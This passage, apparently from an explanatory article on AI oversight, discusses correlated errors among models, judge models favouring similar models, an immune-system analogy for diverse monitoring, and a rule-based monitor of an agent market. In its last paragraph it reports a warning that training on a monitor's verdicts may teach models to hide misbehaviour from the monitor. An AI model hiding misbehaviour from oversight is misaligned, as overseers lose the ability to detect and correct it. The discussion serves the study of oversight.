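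Different models are not fully independent either. The same study found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they tended to make the same mistakes.

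Animal bodies face a similar problem, because their immune cells descend from the same fertilized egg as the cells they inspect. Each developing T cell shuffles parts of the genes for its receptor, so different T cells recognize different targets. Companies could introduce variety by combining several models with human reviewers and simple programs. The program that policed Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market used fixed rules rather than a language model, so it did not share the agents' blind spots. However, it could detect only the patterns its designers had chosen.

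Anderson warns that training models on a monitor's verdicts may teach them to hide misbehaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up, if misbehaviour still earns high rewards.
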